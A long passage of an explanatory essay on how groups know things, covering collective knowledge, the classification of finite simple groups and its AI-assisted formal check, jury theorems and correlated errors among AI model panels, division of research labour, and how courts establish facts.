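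This shows that a group's official view can differ from its members' views, but a view is not necessarily knowledge. Even if the alarm firm is liable, every judge in the case thinks the court got it wrong. The court's finding counts as knowledge only if the votes on the separate conditions are a reliable guide to the truth. That depends on how competent and independent the judges are, as Condorcet's jury theorem makes precise.

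### Knowledge on file

Karl Popper denied that knowledge needs a knower. In a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he separated people's states of mind from the theories, problems and arguments they produce, which others can examine and criticise. He thought that a book of logarithms calculated and printed by a computer contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it. He also asked readers to imagine a disaster that destroys all machines and tools, along with people's memories of how to use them. Civilisation might recover fairly soon if the libraries survived, he thought, but would take thousands of years if they were destroyed too.

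Popper was surely right that libraries matter. But what he called objective knowledge includes false theories and unsolved problems, so it is not knowledge in the ordinary sense. He did not claim that the library, or the society that owns it, knows what is in the books.

The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science can know what its members have established and stored where the relevant specialists can retrieve it, even if no single member holds it. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, he draws on research into distributed cognition, which treats a task such as navigating a ship as thinking done by a crew and its instruments together. To qualify, a group must produce statements, have methods whose function is to make those statements likely to be true, and be able to use them in what it does next. Pharr, in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, reports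 that Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists. Pharr thinks that some specialist communities in philosophy ought to qualify but do not seem to yet.

Bird imagines a Dr N., who makes a discovery in an unfashionable field and publishes it in a journal. He dies, and the few people who read the paper die or forget it. Some years later a professor in another field finds the paper in a routine search and cites it, and the discovery becomes widely known. Bird thinks that science knew the result even when nobody remembered it. If so, a group's knowledge does not depend only on what is in its members' minds at the time.

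Lackey objects that if a group knows something, it should be able to act on it, but nobody could act on a result that everybody had forgotten. Lackey also argues that counterevidence can undermine knowledge. For example, a woman who learns that her thermometer is broken no longer knows the temperature. If the scientific community's knowledge does not consist of anyone's beliefs, it is hard to say what would count as the community learning such a thing. Lackey prefers to say that the community was only in a position to know Dr N.'s result, much as anyone with a telephone directory is in a position to know a stranger's number.

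*Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* (2018) defends Bird on both points. It argues that Lackey's principle about action has two readings, one false and the other harmless to Bird. It also argues that Bird could extend at least two existing theories of how counterevidence affects individuals to cover groups. The reply about action has some force, since a person can know a name that she can't recall when she needs it. But she once learned the name, while perhaps the only people who ever learned Dr N.'s result were a few readers who have since died. Lackey's description seems closer to the ordinary use of "knowing", though the choice of word makes little practical difference.

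### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for real examples of Popper's idea in published research. In 1986 he noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Another set reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and white in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two sets of papers did not cite one another, and nobody seemed to have suggested in print that fish oil might help. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1988 he found eleven neglected connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine.

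A small controlled trial in 1989 tested the first link. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease. Trials of magnesium for migraine have given mixed results.

In 1985 medicine had all the pieces needed to conclude that fish oil helps some people with Raynaud's, but there was nobody in D's position to put them together. Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, allows a group to know an answer when its members each know a part, but only if the group can act on the whole answer. The eight people with the password meet this condition because they can open the safe. Medicine in 1985 did not, because doctors could not have prescribed fish oil for Raynaud's based on a connection that nobody had made. Bird's view need not count it as knowledge either, since a search would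 have found Dr N.'s conclusion but only the premises of Swanson's.

Swanson found a good hypothesis in the library, but those premises did not prove it. Many treatments that ought to work do not, and the trial found that this one failed for some of the patients.

### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups is a better candidate, because its contributors were trying to prove the same theorem. In mathematics, groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. By the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than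 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that no individual has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, admitted in a review that he had not read one of the papers, by John Walter, in complete detail. When an interviewer asked about this, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Gorenstein announced that the proof was finished in 1981, but it lacked an adequate argument about one class of groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied the missing argument in 2004, in more than a thousand pages.

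Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that a theorem is true from knowing its proof. An individual can know that the theorem is true from testimony, as members of the public know from physicists that the Higgs boson exists. Knowing the proof means understanding it and being able to carry it out, and they think only the community of group theorists could do that. If all the contributors understood their own parts, and a few people knew how the parts fitted together, between them they knew the proof. This does not require the community to have a mind, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell deny that it is organised enough to have intentions of its own.

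The proof also contained many errors. Group theorists tolerated "local" errors, which they thought specialists could easily correct when they found them. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts could correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. They note that the line between local and serious errors is vague, and do not claim that every error was local.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math tested much of this. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to translate the proof into about 43.1 million lines for Lean, the program that also checked Alpöge's proof. Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces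 that problem to a false claim in a 1986 argument by Walter, whom colleagues already knew for his local errors. The repair used a new theorem based on Ronald Solomon's 1976 work.

The group theorists were right about the theorem and mostly right about the errors. But they may not have known the proof in 2004, because one part they relied on contained a false step that took more than a routine correction to fix. Whether they did depends on whether another published argument already covered the gap. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found the flaw in "a published argument" and used an alternative route.

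The computer check removes most of the doubt about the proof's steps, but it relies on definitions that perhaps nobody knows to be right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. By mid-November, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Lean accepts the proof. This is good evidence against mistakes such as leaving out a group, which would make the theorem false, so Lean should reject any proof of it. It is weaker evidence against a definition loose enough to include groups that don't belong.

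According to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, each part of a proof needs somebody who understands it. A co-author of the physics paper who wondered about a number could ask the colleague who had worked it out. There may not yet be a colleague to ask about the definitions, although at 5,600 lines they are short enough for a handful of specialists to read.

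## How a procedure can be more accurate than its participants

Suppose three specialists separately read Axiom's definitions, and each has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the definitions are right. If they vote, the majority will be correct about 78% of the time, so the vote is more accurate than any of the voters. The reliance claim needs some mechanism of this kind. The best-known example is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

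### Counting heads

Condorcet's theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. Each voter must have the same better-than-half chance of being right, and the votes must be independent, so that one voter's error doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Under these conditions, the majority in an odd-numbered group becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The theorem covers only one question at a time, so it doesn't rule out the discursive dilemma, in which majorities on linked questions contradict each other.

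Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.7, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With eleven voters, this rises to 0.92.

The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than its individual members when each is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time. If voters differ in ability, adding more of them can also reduce accuracy. A voter who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two colleagues who are right 60% of the time, since that majority is right only 79% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* explains that the most accurate rule gives better voters more weight, which in this example would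 let the best voter decide alone.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose voters who are each right 70% of the time judge independently in half of cases and all copy one voter's judgement in the other half. The majority of eleven voters is then right in 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 81%, of cases. Adding more voters can't raise this above 85%, because it doesn't help in the cases where they all copy one person.

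Copying can do even more damage if each voter decides separately whether to follow an opinion leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the majority of a large crowd is then almost certain to be right only if each voter's chance of following is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each voter's accuracy. For voters who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. Above that limit, most of a large crowd will be wrong whenever the leader is, so the majority is right only as often as the leader.

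A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never meet may still share evidence, training or an overheated room. If an innocent man looks exactly like the burglar on the security film, most jurors will make the same mistake, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose the evidence is misleading in one case in ten, and each juror is right 25% of the time in those cases and 75% of the time in the rest. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall, but no jury, however large, can be right in more than 90% of cases.

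| How voters who are each right 70% of the time behave | 3 voters | 11 voters | A very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge independently | 78% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Half the time, all copy one person | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| Each separately copies a leader half the time | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| The evidence misleads in one case in ten | 78% | 87% | 90% |

Talking to one another makes jurors less independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann think it can still help. A juror who noticed that the man on the film was left-handed can tell the other eleven, and this may turn a misleading case into an easy one.

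### Panels of AI models

People who want a more reliable answer from AI often ask several models and take the majority answer. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes, and they mostly do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If nine models this accurate had voted independently, their combined vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Their actual combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

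Kohli estimates how many independent votes *k* judges are worth with the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The models' *r* was 0.39, so nine of them were worth about 2.2 votes. A thousand with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli's corresponding figure for people judging the same sentences was 5.8.

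In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement is expected, since good test questions include wrong answers that tempt everybody. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

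Choosing models from different families may also help less than hoped. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. Two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated.

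Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, both must be wrong about one of the claims. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure a procedure's accuracy without some other way to find the truth. But the test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

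A panel's vote may be wrong even when one of its members has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This does not show that the panel knew nearly all of Colombian law, because 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

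A procedure that picks one of several models' answers cannot be right when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that all 67 models studied, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together.

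Suppose three models answer four questions. On one panel, all three miss the first question, and only one model misses each of the other three, a different model each time. On a second panel, all three get the first question right, and two models miss each of the other three, a different pair each time. On both panels, every model gets two questions right and every pair of models shares exactly one mistake. But a majority vote gets three questions right on the first panel and only one on the second. Someone who could always tell which model to believe would get three right on the first panel and all four on the second.

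### Dividing the work

A community can also gain when its members pursue different theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on the theory that they drift. Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that geology benefited from du Toit's choice, even if it was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

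Suppose ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A works with probability 0.7 and method B with probability 0.3, independently of each other, and neither is more likely to work if more than one researcher tries it. If each researcher chooses the method more likely to work, all ten use A, and the group succeeds 70% of the time. If some use A and others use B, the group fails only when both methods fail. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the group succeeds 79% of the time.

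Kitcher claims that selfish researchers may divide the work without anyone telling them to. Suppose each method that succeeds earns a prize, which the people who used it share equally. If all ten researchers use A, each can expect 0.07 of a prize, while the first to switch to B can expect 0.3. Others follow until seven use A and three use B, when each can expect 0.1. Switching stops there because a fourth person on B would expect only 0.075.

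In general, about *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) of *N* researchers end up using the first method, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two methods' chances of success. Kitcher's own version assumes that the methods cannot both succeed, which changes the community's chance of success but not this split.

The example assumes, for simplicity, that one person can realise a method's full potential. If method B needs three people, nobody will want to switch first, because someone who switched alone would gain nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director, who can move a whole team at once.

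Researchers must also know what the others are doing to divide their work well. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easy project and one that needed more people. When all of them could see each other's choices, they divided themselves well between the two. When each could see only the nearest colleagues, nobody worked on the harder project, because each researcher saw few people on the easy one and concluded that it was short of staff.

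Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a method has an objective 30% chance of working. They argue that a method either can or can't reveal the molecule's structure, so the figure can only be somebody's estimate, and estimates differ. In their simulations, when people disagreed about how hard the projects were, too many of them usually chose the easier one.

In real science, most of the credit goes to whoever finishes first. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. But a successful replication is a second success, and *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages replication. This problem doesn't arise in Kitcher's model, which assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Where published successes are sometimes false,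 a community needs people to check them, but a rule that rewards discovery gives them little credit for doing so.

### Criticism

Criticism can let one person correct a mistake that everybody else has made, whereas voting lets a majority outweigh the mistakes of a few. Suppose an argument contains a flaw that each of ten readers independently has a 20% chance of noticing. If they vote on whether the argument is sound, the chance that most of them will have noticed the flaw is 0.6%. If any reader who notices it can point it out, and the others will then recognise it, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This works when flaws are hard to find but easy to recognise once pointed out, a condition that adversarial trials and proposals for debate between AI systems also rely on.

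In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that science can be objective even though scientists are not. In his view, a scientist may be as attached to his own theory as he likes, provided that his rivals are free to attack it. Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that happened to match the results of scientists elsewhere. He denied that this would be science, because Crusoe had nobody but himself to check his work.

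In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the matching social norm, organised scepticism, which expects scientists to examine every claim by impersonal standards before accepting it. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to this scrutiny rather than to unusual honesty among scientists. Scientists often fail to apply this norm to their own ideas. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the moon rocks from the Apollo missions and found that many were stubbornly committed to their own hypotheses. This is a problem for Merton if the norm describes each scientist, but not for Popper, who needed scientists only to be sceptical of one another's ideas.

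In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions for a well-run scientific community, and each addresses a way the readers in the example above can fail. The community needs public forums for criticism, because otherwise the readers may have nowhere to publish an objection. It needs "uptake" of that criticism, meaning that people must sometimes change their minds and not just ignore objections. It needs shared standards for judging objections. Finally, it needs "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that readers don't dismiss an objection because a junior colleague raised it. The equality is tempered because expertise may earn someone a better hearing, but wealth and social position may not.

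Correlated errors weaken criticism as well as voting. If all ten readers learned the subject from the same textbook, they may all miss an error they learned from it. Longino therefore wanted critics with different backgrounds, who are more likely to notice assumptions the others do not know they are making.

In *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021), the journalist Jonathan Rauch reduced the process of establishing truth to two rules, which he applied to journalism and law as well as science. "No one gets the final say" means that every claim remains open to challenge. "No one has personal authority" means that a check counts only if anybody else could carry it out and get the same result. The first rule fits science better than law, since a highest court's rulings are final even though they can be wrong.

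### Honest researchers who go wrong together

Sharing evidence freely can mislead a community. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who test two rival theories and share their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social epistemology, groups that communicated less were more likely to settle on the right theory. In a tightly connected group, an unlucky early result reaches everybody, and they may all abandon the better theory. Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers, where early evidence favoured acid as the cause and researchers neglected the correct bacterial explanation for decades. Later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that communicating less helps mainly when the theories are hard to tell apart.

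Someone with money can produce a similar effect on purpose, without bribing anyone. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models this, with heart drugs as the main example. For years many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that this would prevent sudden death. In 1989 a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo.

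Suppose half the researchers in such a field honestly judge a drug by its effect on heartbeats, which makes it look good, and the other half judge it by how many patients die, which makes it look bad. Each team publishes one study a year, so the evidence is evenly divided. The manufacturer then gives the first half enough grant money for each team to publish three studies a year. Three-quarters of new studies now favour the drug, although nobody has falsified a result or changed a method. In Holman and Bruner's model, the imbalance grows over time because productive researchers get more jobs and more influence over their successors.

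Checking each study for fraud would find nothing wrong. Holman and Bruner warn that public funding, an obvious remedy, could make the bias worse without further restrictions. If a public funder simply backs the researchers with the best publication records, it will favour those whom the manufacturer has already made productive.

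## How courts settle disputed facts

Criminal courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries rely on defence lawyers to find what is wrong with the prosecution's case. A defence lawyer can't ignore that case for lack of interest, as a scientist can ignore a rival's theory. Unlike scientists, courts must also reach a decision by a certain date, however thin the evidence is.

### From charge to verdict

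Suppose prosecutors charge a man with burgling a shop. They have the burden of proof, so they lose if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. They must prove every element of the offence: here, roughly, that he entered the shop, had no right to be there and intended to steal. With a few exceptions, the man doesn't have to prove anything. In England, for example, if there is some evidence that a gang forced him to do it, the prosecution must disprove this. Insanity is an exception, so if he pleads it, he must show that he was probably insane.

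The judge decides what the jury may hear. Evidence must first be relevant, which under the US Federal Rules of Evidence means having "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains how to measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of finding the evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000. Finding a hair of his colour at the scene is 40 times more likely if he is guilty, and a DNA match is 200 times more likely. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 8,000 to 1,000, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

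Multiplying like this is right only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If two security cameras point at the same spot and one films a stranger who looks like the defendant, the other will probably film him too, so the second recording adds little.

Judges also exclude a good deal of relevant evidence. They exclude most hearsay because nobody can question the person who made the original statement. They often exclude earlier convictions, which jurors might take too seriously. They exclude confessions that the police obtained by threats, partly because frightened people confess to things they haven't done and partly to discourage the police from making threats. Lawyers may not reveal what their clients told them, however useful it would be, because clients would otherwise be afraid to speak frankly.

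Each side calls its own witnesses, and the other side cross-examines them. Cross-examination took centuries to develop. *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law* describes an early English jury whose members simply swore that one of five accused men was law-abiding and the other four, who were later hanged, were thieves. The American scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The defence lawyer may use it to get the witness who saw the van to admit that the street was dark and that she first told the police the van was a different colour. It works less well against a confident expert whose methods neither the lawyer nor the jurors understand, and it can make a nervous but truthful witness look like a liar.

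The jurors then discuss the case in private and announce a verdict without giving reasons. If they convict, the man can appeal, but the appeal court mostly considers whether the judge made a legal mistake or whether important new evidence has emerged. It seldom hears the witnesses again. If they acquit, the prosecution usually cannot appeal.

### How sure the jury must be

Most civil cases require proof that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for decisions such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. Judges generally refuse to turn these phrases into percentages. One American appeals court thought that even defining reasonable doubt would "muddy the water". Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, complains in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law*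 that the reasonable doubt standard is "abysmally unclear" to the people who have to apply it.

Legal probabilists, who think standards of proof are best understood as probabilities, derive the required probability of guilt from how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, *I* the harm of convicting an innocent person and *G* the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*I* and acquitting has an expected harm of *pG*, so convicting is better when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *I*/*G*. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone said it was better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as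 bad, the threshold is about 91%.

A higher threshold for conviction protects innocent people but produces more mistakes overall. Suppose 100 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty. A court with a 50% threshold would convict them all, including about 20 innocent people, while a court with a 90% threshold would acquit them all, including about 80 guilty ones. The second court would make about four times as many mistakes, but if false convictions are nine times as bad as false acquittals, it would do less than half as much harm.

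Laudan came to think that people worry too much about false convictions. According to a review of his later book, *The Law's Flaws*, he estimated that false acquittals do 4.7 times as much total harm as false convictions, counting injuries to the victims of violent crime. But total harm depends on the number of mistakes as well as how bad each one is, so his figure could be right even if one false conviction is far worse than one false acquittal. The threshold for conviction depends on how bad a single false conviction is compared with a single false acquittal.

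### When the judge asks the questions

In much of continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry. He reads the case file before the trial, questions the witnesses and usually gives written reasons for the decision, which he may make with other judges or lay members of the court. The lawyers can propose further questions and witnesses. English-speakers call such systems "inquisitorial", which Goldman considers "a very bad label". Many of these systems also let prosecutors appeal acquittals. Italian courts convicted the American student Amanda Knox of murder in 2009, acquitted her in 2011, annulled the acquittal in 2013, convicted her again in 2014 and finally cleared her in 2015.

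The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a judge who investigates has to form a theory early to know what to ask, and will then tend to notice whatever fits it. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this by giving students evidence about a fight. Some had first received information that made them expect the defendant to be guilty. Hearing the evidence from two opposing advocates reduced the effect of this expectation.

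That experiment concerned only how people present evidence, but someone has to find the evidence first. In an adversarial system, each side looks for evidence that helps it and has little reason to volunteer the rest, which the legal historian John Langbein called the combat effect. A rich defendant can also afford a better search than a poor one, which he called the wealth effect. Damaska complains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that during a century of debate, people had often confused the presentation of evidence with its collection and with the rules on what courts may hear. A country could have a neutral official collect the evidence and two opposed lawyers present it.

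Nobody seems to have shown which system makes fewer mistakes. Laudan also sees no convincing reason to think that juries are more accurate than judges, and suspects that the case for juries is political. Some people defend the adversarial system on grounds other than accuracy. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) defends it as a way of respecting the dignity of the accused, and contrasts the role it gives defence lawyers with their role in totalitarian states. This is a good argument for giving defendants loyal lawyers, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the verdict.

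### Rules that help and rules that hinder

Goldman holds that a trial's main purpose is to reach an accurate verdict. Laudan agrees, calling a trial "first and foremost an epistemic engine", a device for finding out the truth. He separates three aims that lawyers usually discuss together: making fewer errors, making the less harmful kind of error, and serving values unrelated to error. As an example of the third aim, courts usually cannot try foreign diplomats, however strong the evidence, because governments want good relations with one another.

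Laudan proposes to work out first which rules courts would have if they cared only about truth, then bring the other values back. He compares this to Galileo, who worked out how bodies fall without air resistance before accounting for it. Many American rules do badly on this test. One of his main targets is double jeopardy, the rule against trying a person twice for the same crime, which prevents appeals against acquittals. He says this "guarantees far more errors than are necessary".

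He is probably right about the total, but the kind of error matters here too. Suppose the court described earlier, which convicts 95% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones, tries 900 guilty people and 100 innocent ones. It acquits 45 of the guilty and convicts 5 of the innocent. If it retries everyone it acquits, and the second trial is just as accurate and independent of the first, only about 2 guilty people end up acquitted, but about 10 innocent people in total are convicted. If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the benefit and harm of the retrials cancel out exactly.

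Some reforms avoid this kind of trade-off. Goldman describes the economist Roger Koppl's work on forensic laboratories, which analyse evidence such as blood and fingerprints. Typically a single laboratory serves each area, and its staff know that prosecutors hope for a match. Koppl argued that several laboratories should examine the same evidence. In an experiment that imitated this situation, having three participants send reports, rather than one, cut the error rate by two-thirds. Goldman adds that it may help to keep the laboratories from knowing each other's findings, since they could otherwise coordinate their answers.

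### Acquitting someone you believe guilty

A juror who has read in a newspaper that the defendant confessed may then hear the judge rule that the jury must not consider the confession. She can't stop believing he is guilty just because of the ruling. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained how she can still do her duty. He defined believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. Because people can choose what they accept even when they can't choose what they believe, the juror can believe the man is guilty and still refuse to use this as a premise in reaching her verdict.

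A juror's verdict can differ from her belief even when the judge has excluded no evidence. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty may well believe that he is, but she should acquit him if she has a reasonable doubt. She isn't lying, because "not guilty" means only that the prosecution has not proved its case. In 1995 a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering his former wife and her friend, and in 1997 a civil jury found him responsible for their deaths. Both verdicts could be correct, because the second jury needed less proof.

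Cohen's distinction shows what jurors ought to do, but they may find it hard. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined dozens of experiments and found that evidence still influenced mock jurors after a judge had told them to disregard it. The distinction also fits acquittals better than convictions. A juror who thinks a man is innocent, but convicts him because all the evidence she may consider points to his guilt, publicly declares something she believes is false.

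### Verdicts the public can believe

In *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson argued that courts try to reach verdicts that the public can accept as statements about what happened. If people believe a man was imprisoned because he broke into a shop, they learn not to break into shops, but if they believe he was imprisoned because there was enough evidence against him, they learn only not to leave evidence.

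Nesson used this to explain a case that had puzzled lawyers since the 1970s. A bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees the accident. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. The probability that one of its buses hit her is well over 50%, yet most lawyers think she should lose if she has no other evidence. Nesson argued that everybody could see that a verdict in her favour was a bet. But when a witness testifies, the public can assume that the jurors, who watched the witness testify, had good reason to believe her.

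Critics, including the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Neil Cohen, were not persuaded by Nesson's argument. If verdicts need to look like statements about events, courts have a reason to hide their doubts, and perhaps to resist new evidence that a prisoner is innocent. The public may also care less than Nesson supposed about the difference between statistics and testimony. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match and an estimate of how rare the profile is. Public acceptance is a poor guide to the quality of a procedure, since people accepted trial by ordeal for centuries.

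### The gatecrasher

Cohen had invented a starker example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. They issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that he is one of them is 50.1%. If "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%, he should lose. The same reasoning applies to every other spectator, so the organisers could collect from all 1,000, including the 499 who had already paid.

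Almost everyone thinks the spectator should win, even though this would make the courts slightly less accurate. Finding for all the spectators would produce 501 mistakes, compared with 499 if the courts found against them all.

Raising the threshold doesn't help. In an example from Nesson, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% derived from Blackstone's ratio. Acquitting them all would free 99 killers to spare one innocent man, yet most people who consider the case think a court could not convict any of them on this evidence alone.

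A few writers conclude that these intuitions are a prejudice against numbers, since eyewitnesses are often wrong too. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells found that people who heard only a bare statistic were much less willing to find a bus company liable for an accident than people who heard other kinds of evidence, even when both groups thought the company equally likely to have caused it. Others reply that a court should be suspicious when a claimant offers only a statistic, because the claimant may not have looked for anything better. This could explain why Mrs Brown loses, but it doesn't explain the rodeo case, where there is no better evidence to find.

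Philosophers have tried to identify what the statistic lacks. In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, Pardo (2026) describes "an explosion of recent scholarship" that applies the theory of knowledge to legal proof.

One suggestion is sensitivity, which a finding has if the court would not have made it had it been false. If the spectator had paid, the statistics would have been almost the same, so he would still have lost. If a witness says she saw him climb the fence, the finding is probably sensitive, since she would not have said so if he had paid at the gate. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, who defended this idea in 2012, pointed out that insensitive findings also remove people's reason to obey the law, since a spectator who will lose whether or not he pays gains nothing in court by paying. But sensitivity can depend on things the jury cannot know. If the witness saw him climb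 the fence but hated him so much that she would have accused him even if he had paid, the finding is insensitive, although she told the truth and the jury had good reason to believe her.

The philosopher Martin Smith proposed normic support instead. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim could be false despite the evidence only for some special reason. If the spectator paid even though the witness says he climbed the fence, the witness must have lied or made a mistake, and there must be a reason why. But no such explanation is needed if he paid even though 501 others did not, because somebody had to be among the 499 who paid. This captures the difference well, but it may exclude too much. Police sometimes find a suspect only by searching a DNA database. Smith treats such evidence like the rodeo statistics, because a few people may share the profile and a coincidental match therefore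 needs no special explanation. A Missouri court, however, held in 2008 that a DNA match can be enough to convict if the chance of another source is one in a quintillion (a billion billion).

Georgi Gardiner defends a third view, that a court must rule out every relevant way the accusation could be false, even the improbable ones. The organisers have not ruled out the obvious possibility that this spectator was one of the 499 who paid. But without an independent test of relevance, the theory only restates the verdicts that people already favour. The test would have to separate the possibility that the prisoner in the dock is the one who took no part, which is presumably relevant, from the possibility that a witness has an identical twin nobody knows about, which presumably is not.

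### Two elements at 70%

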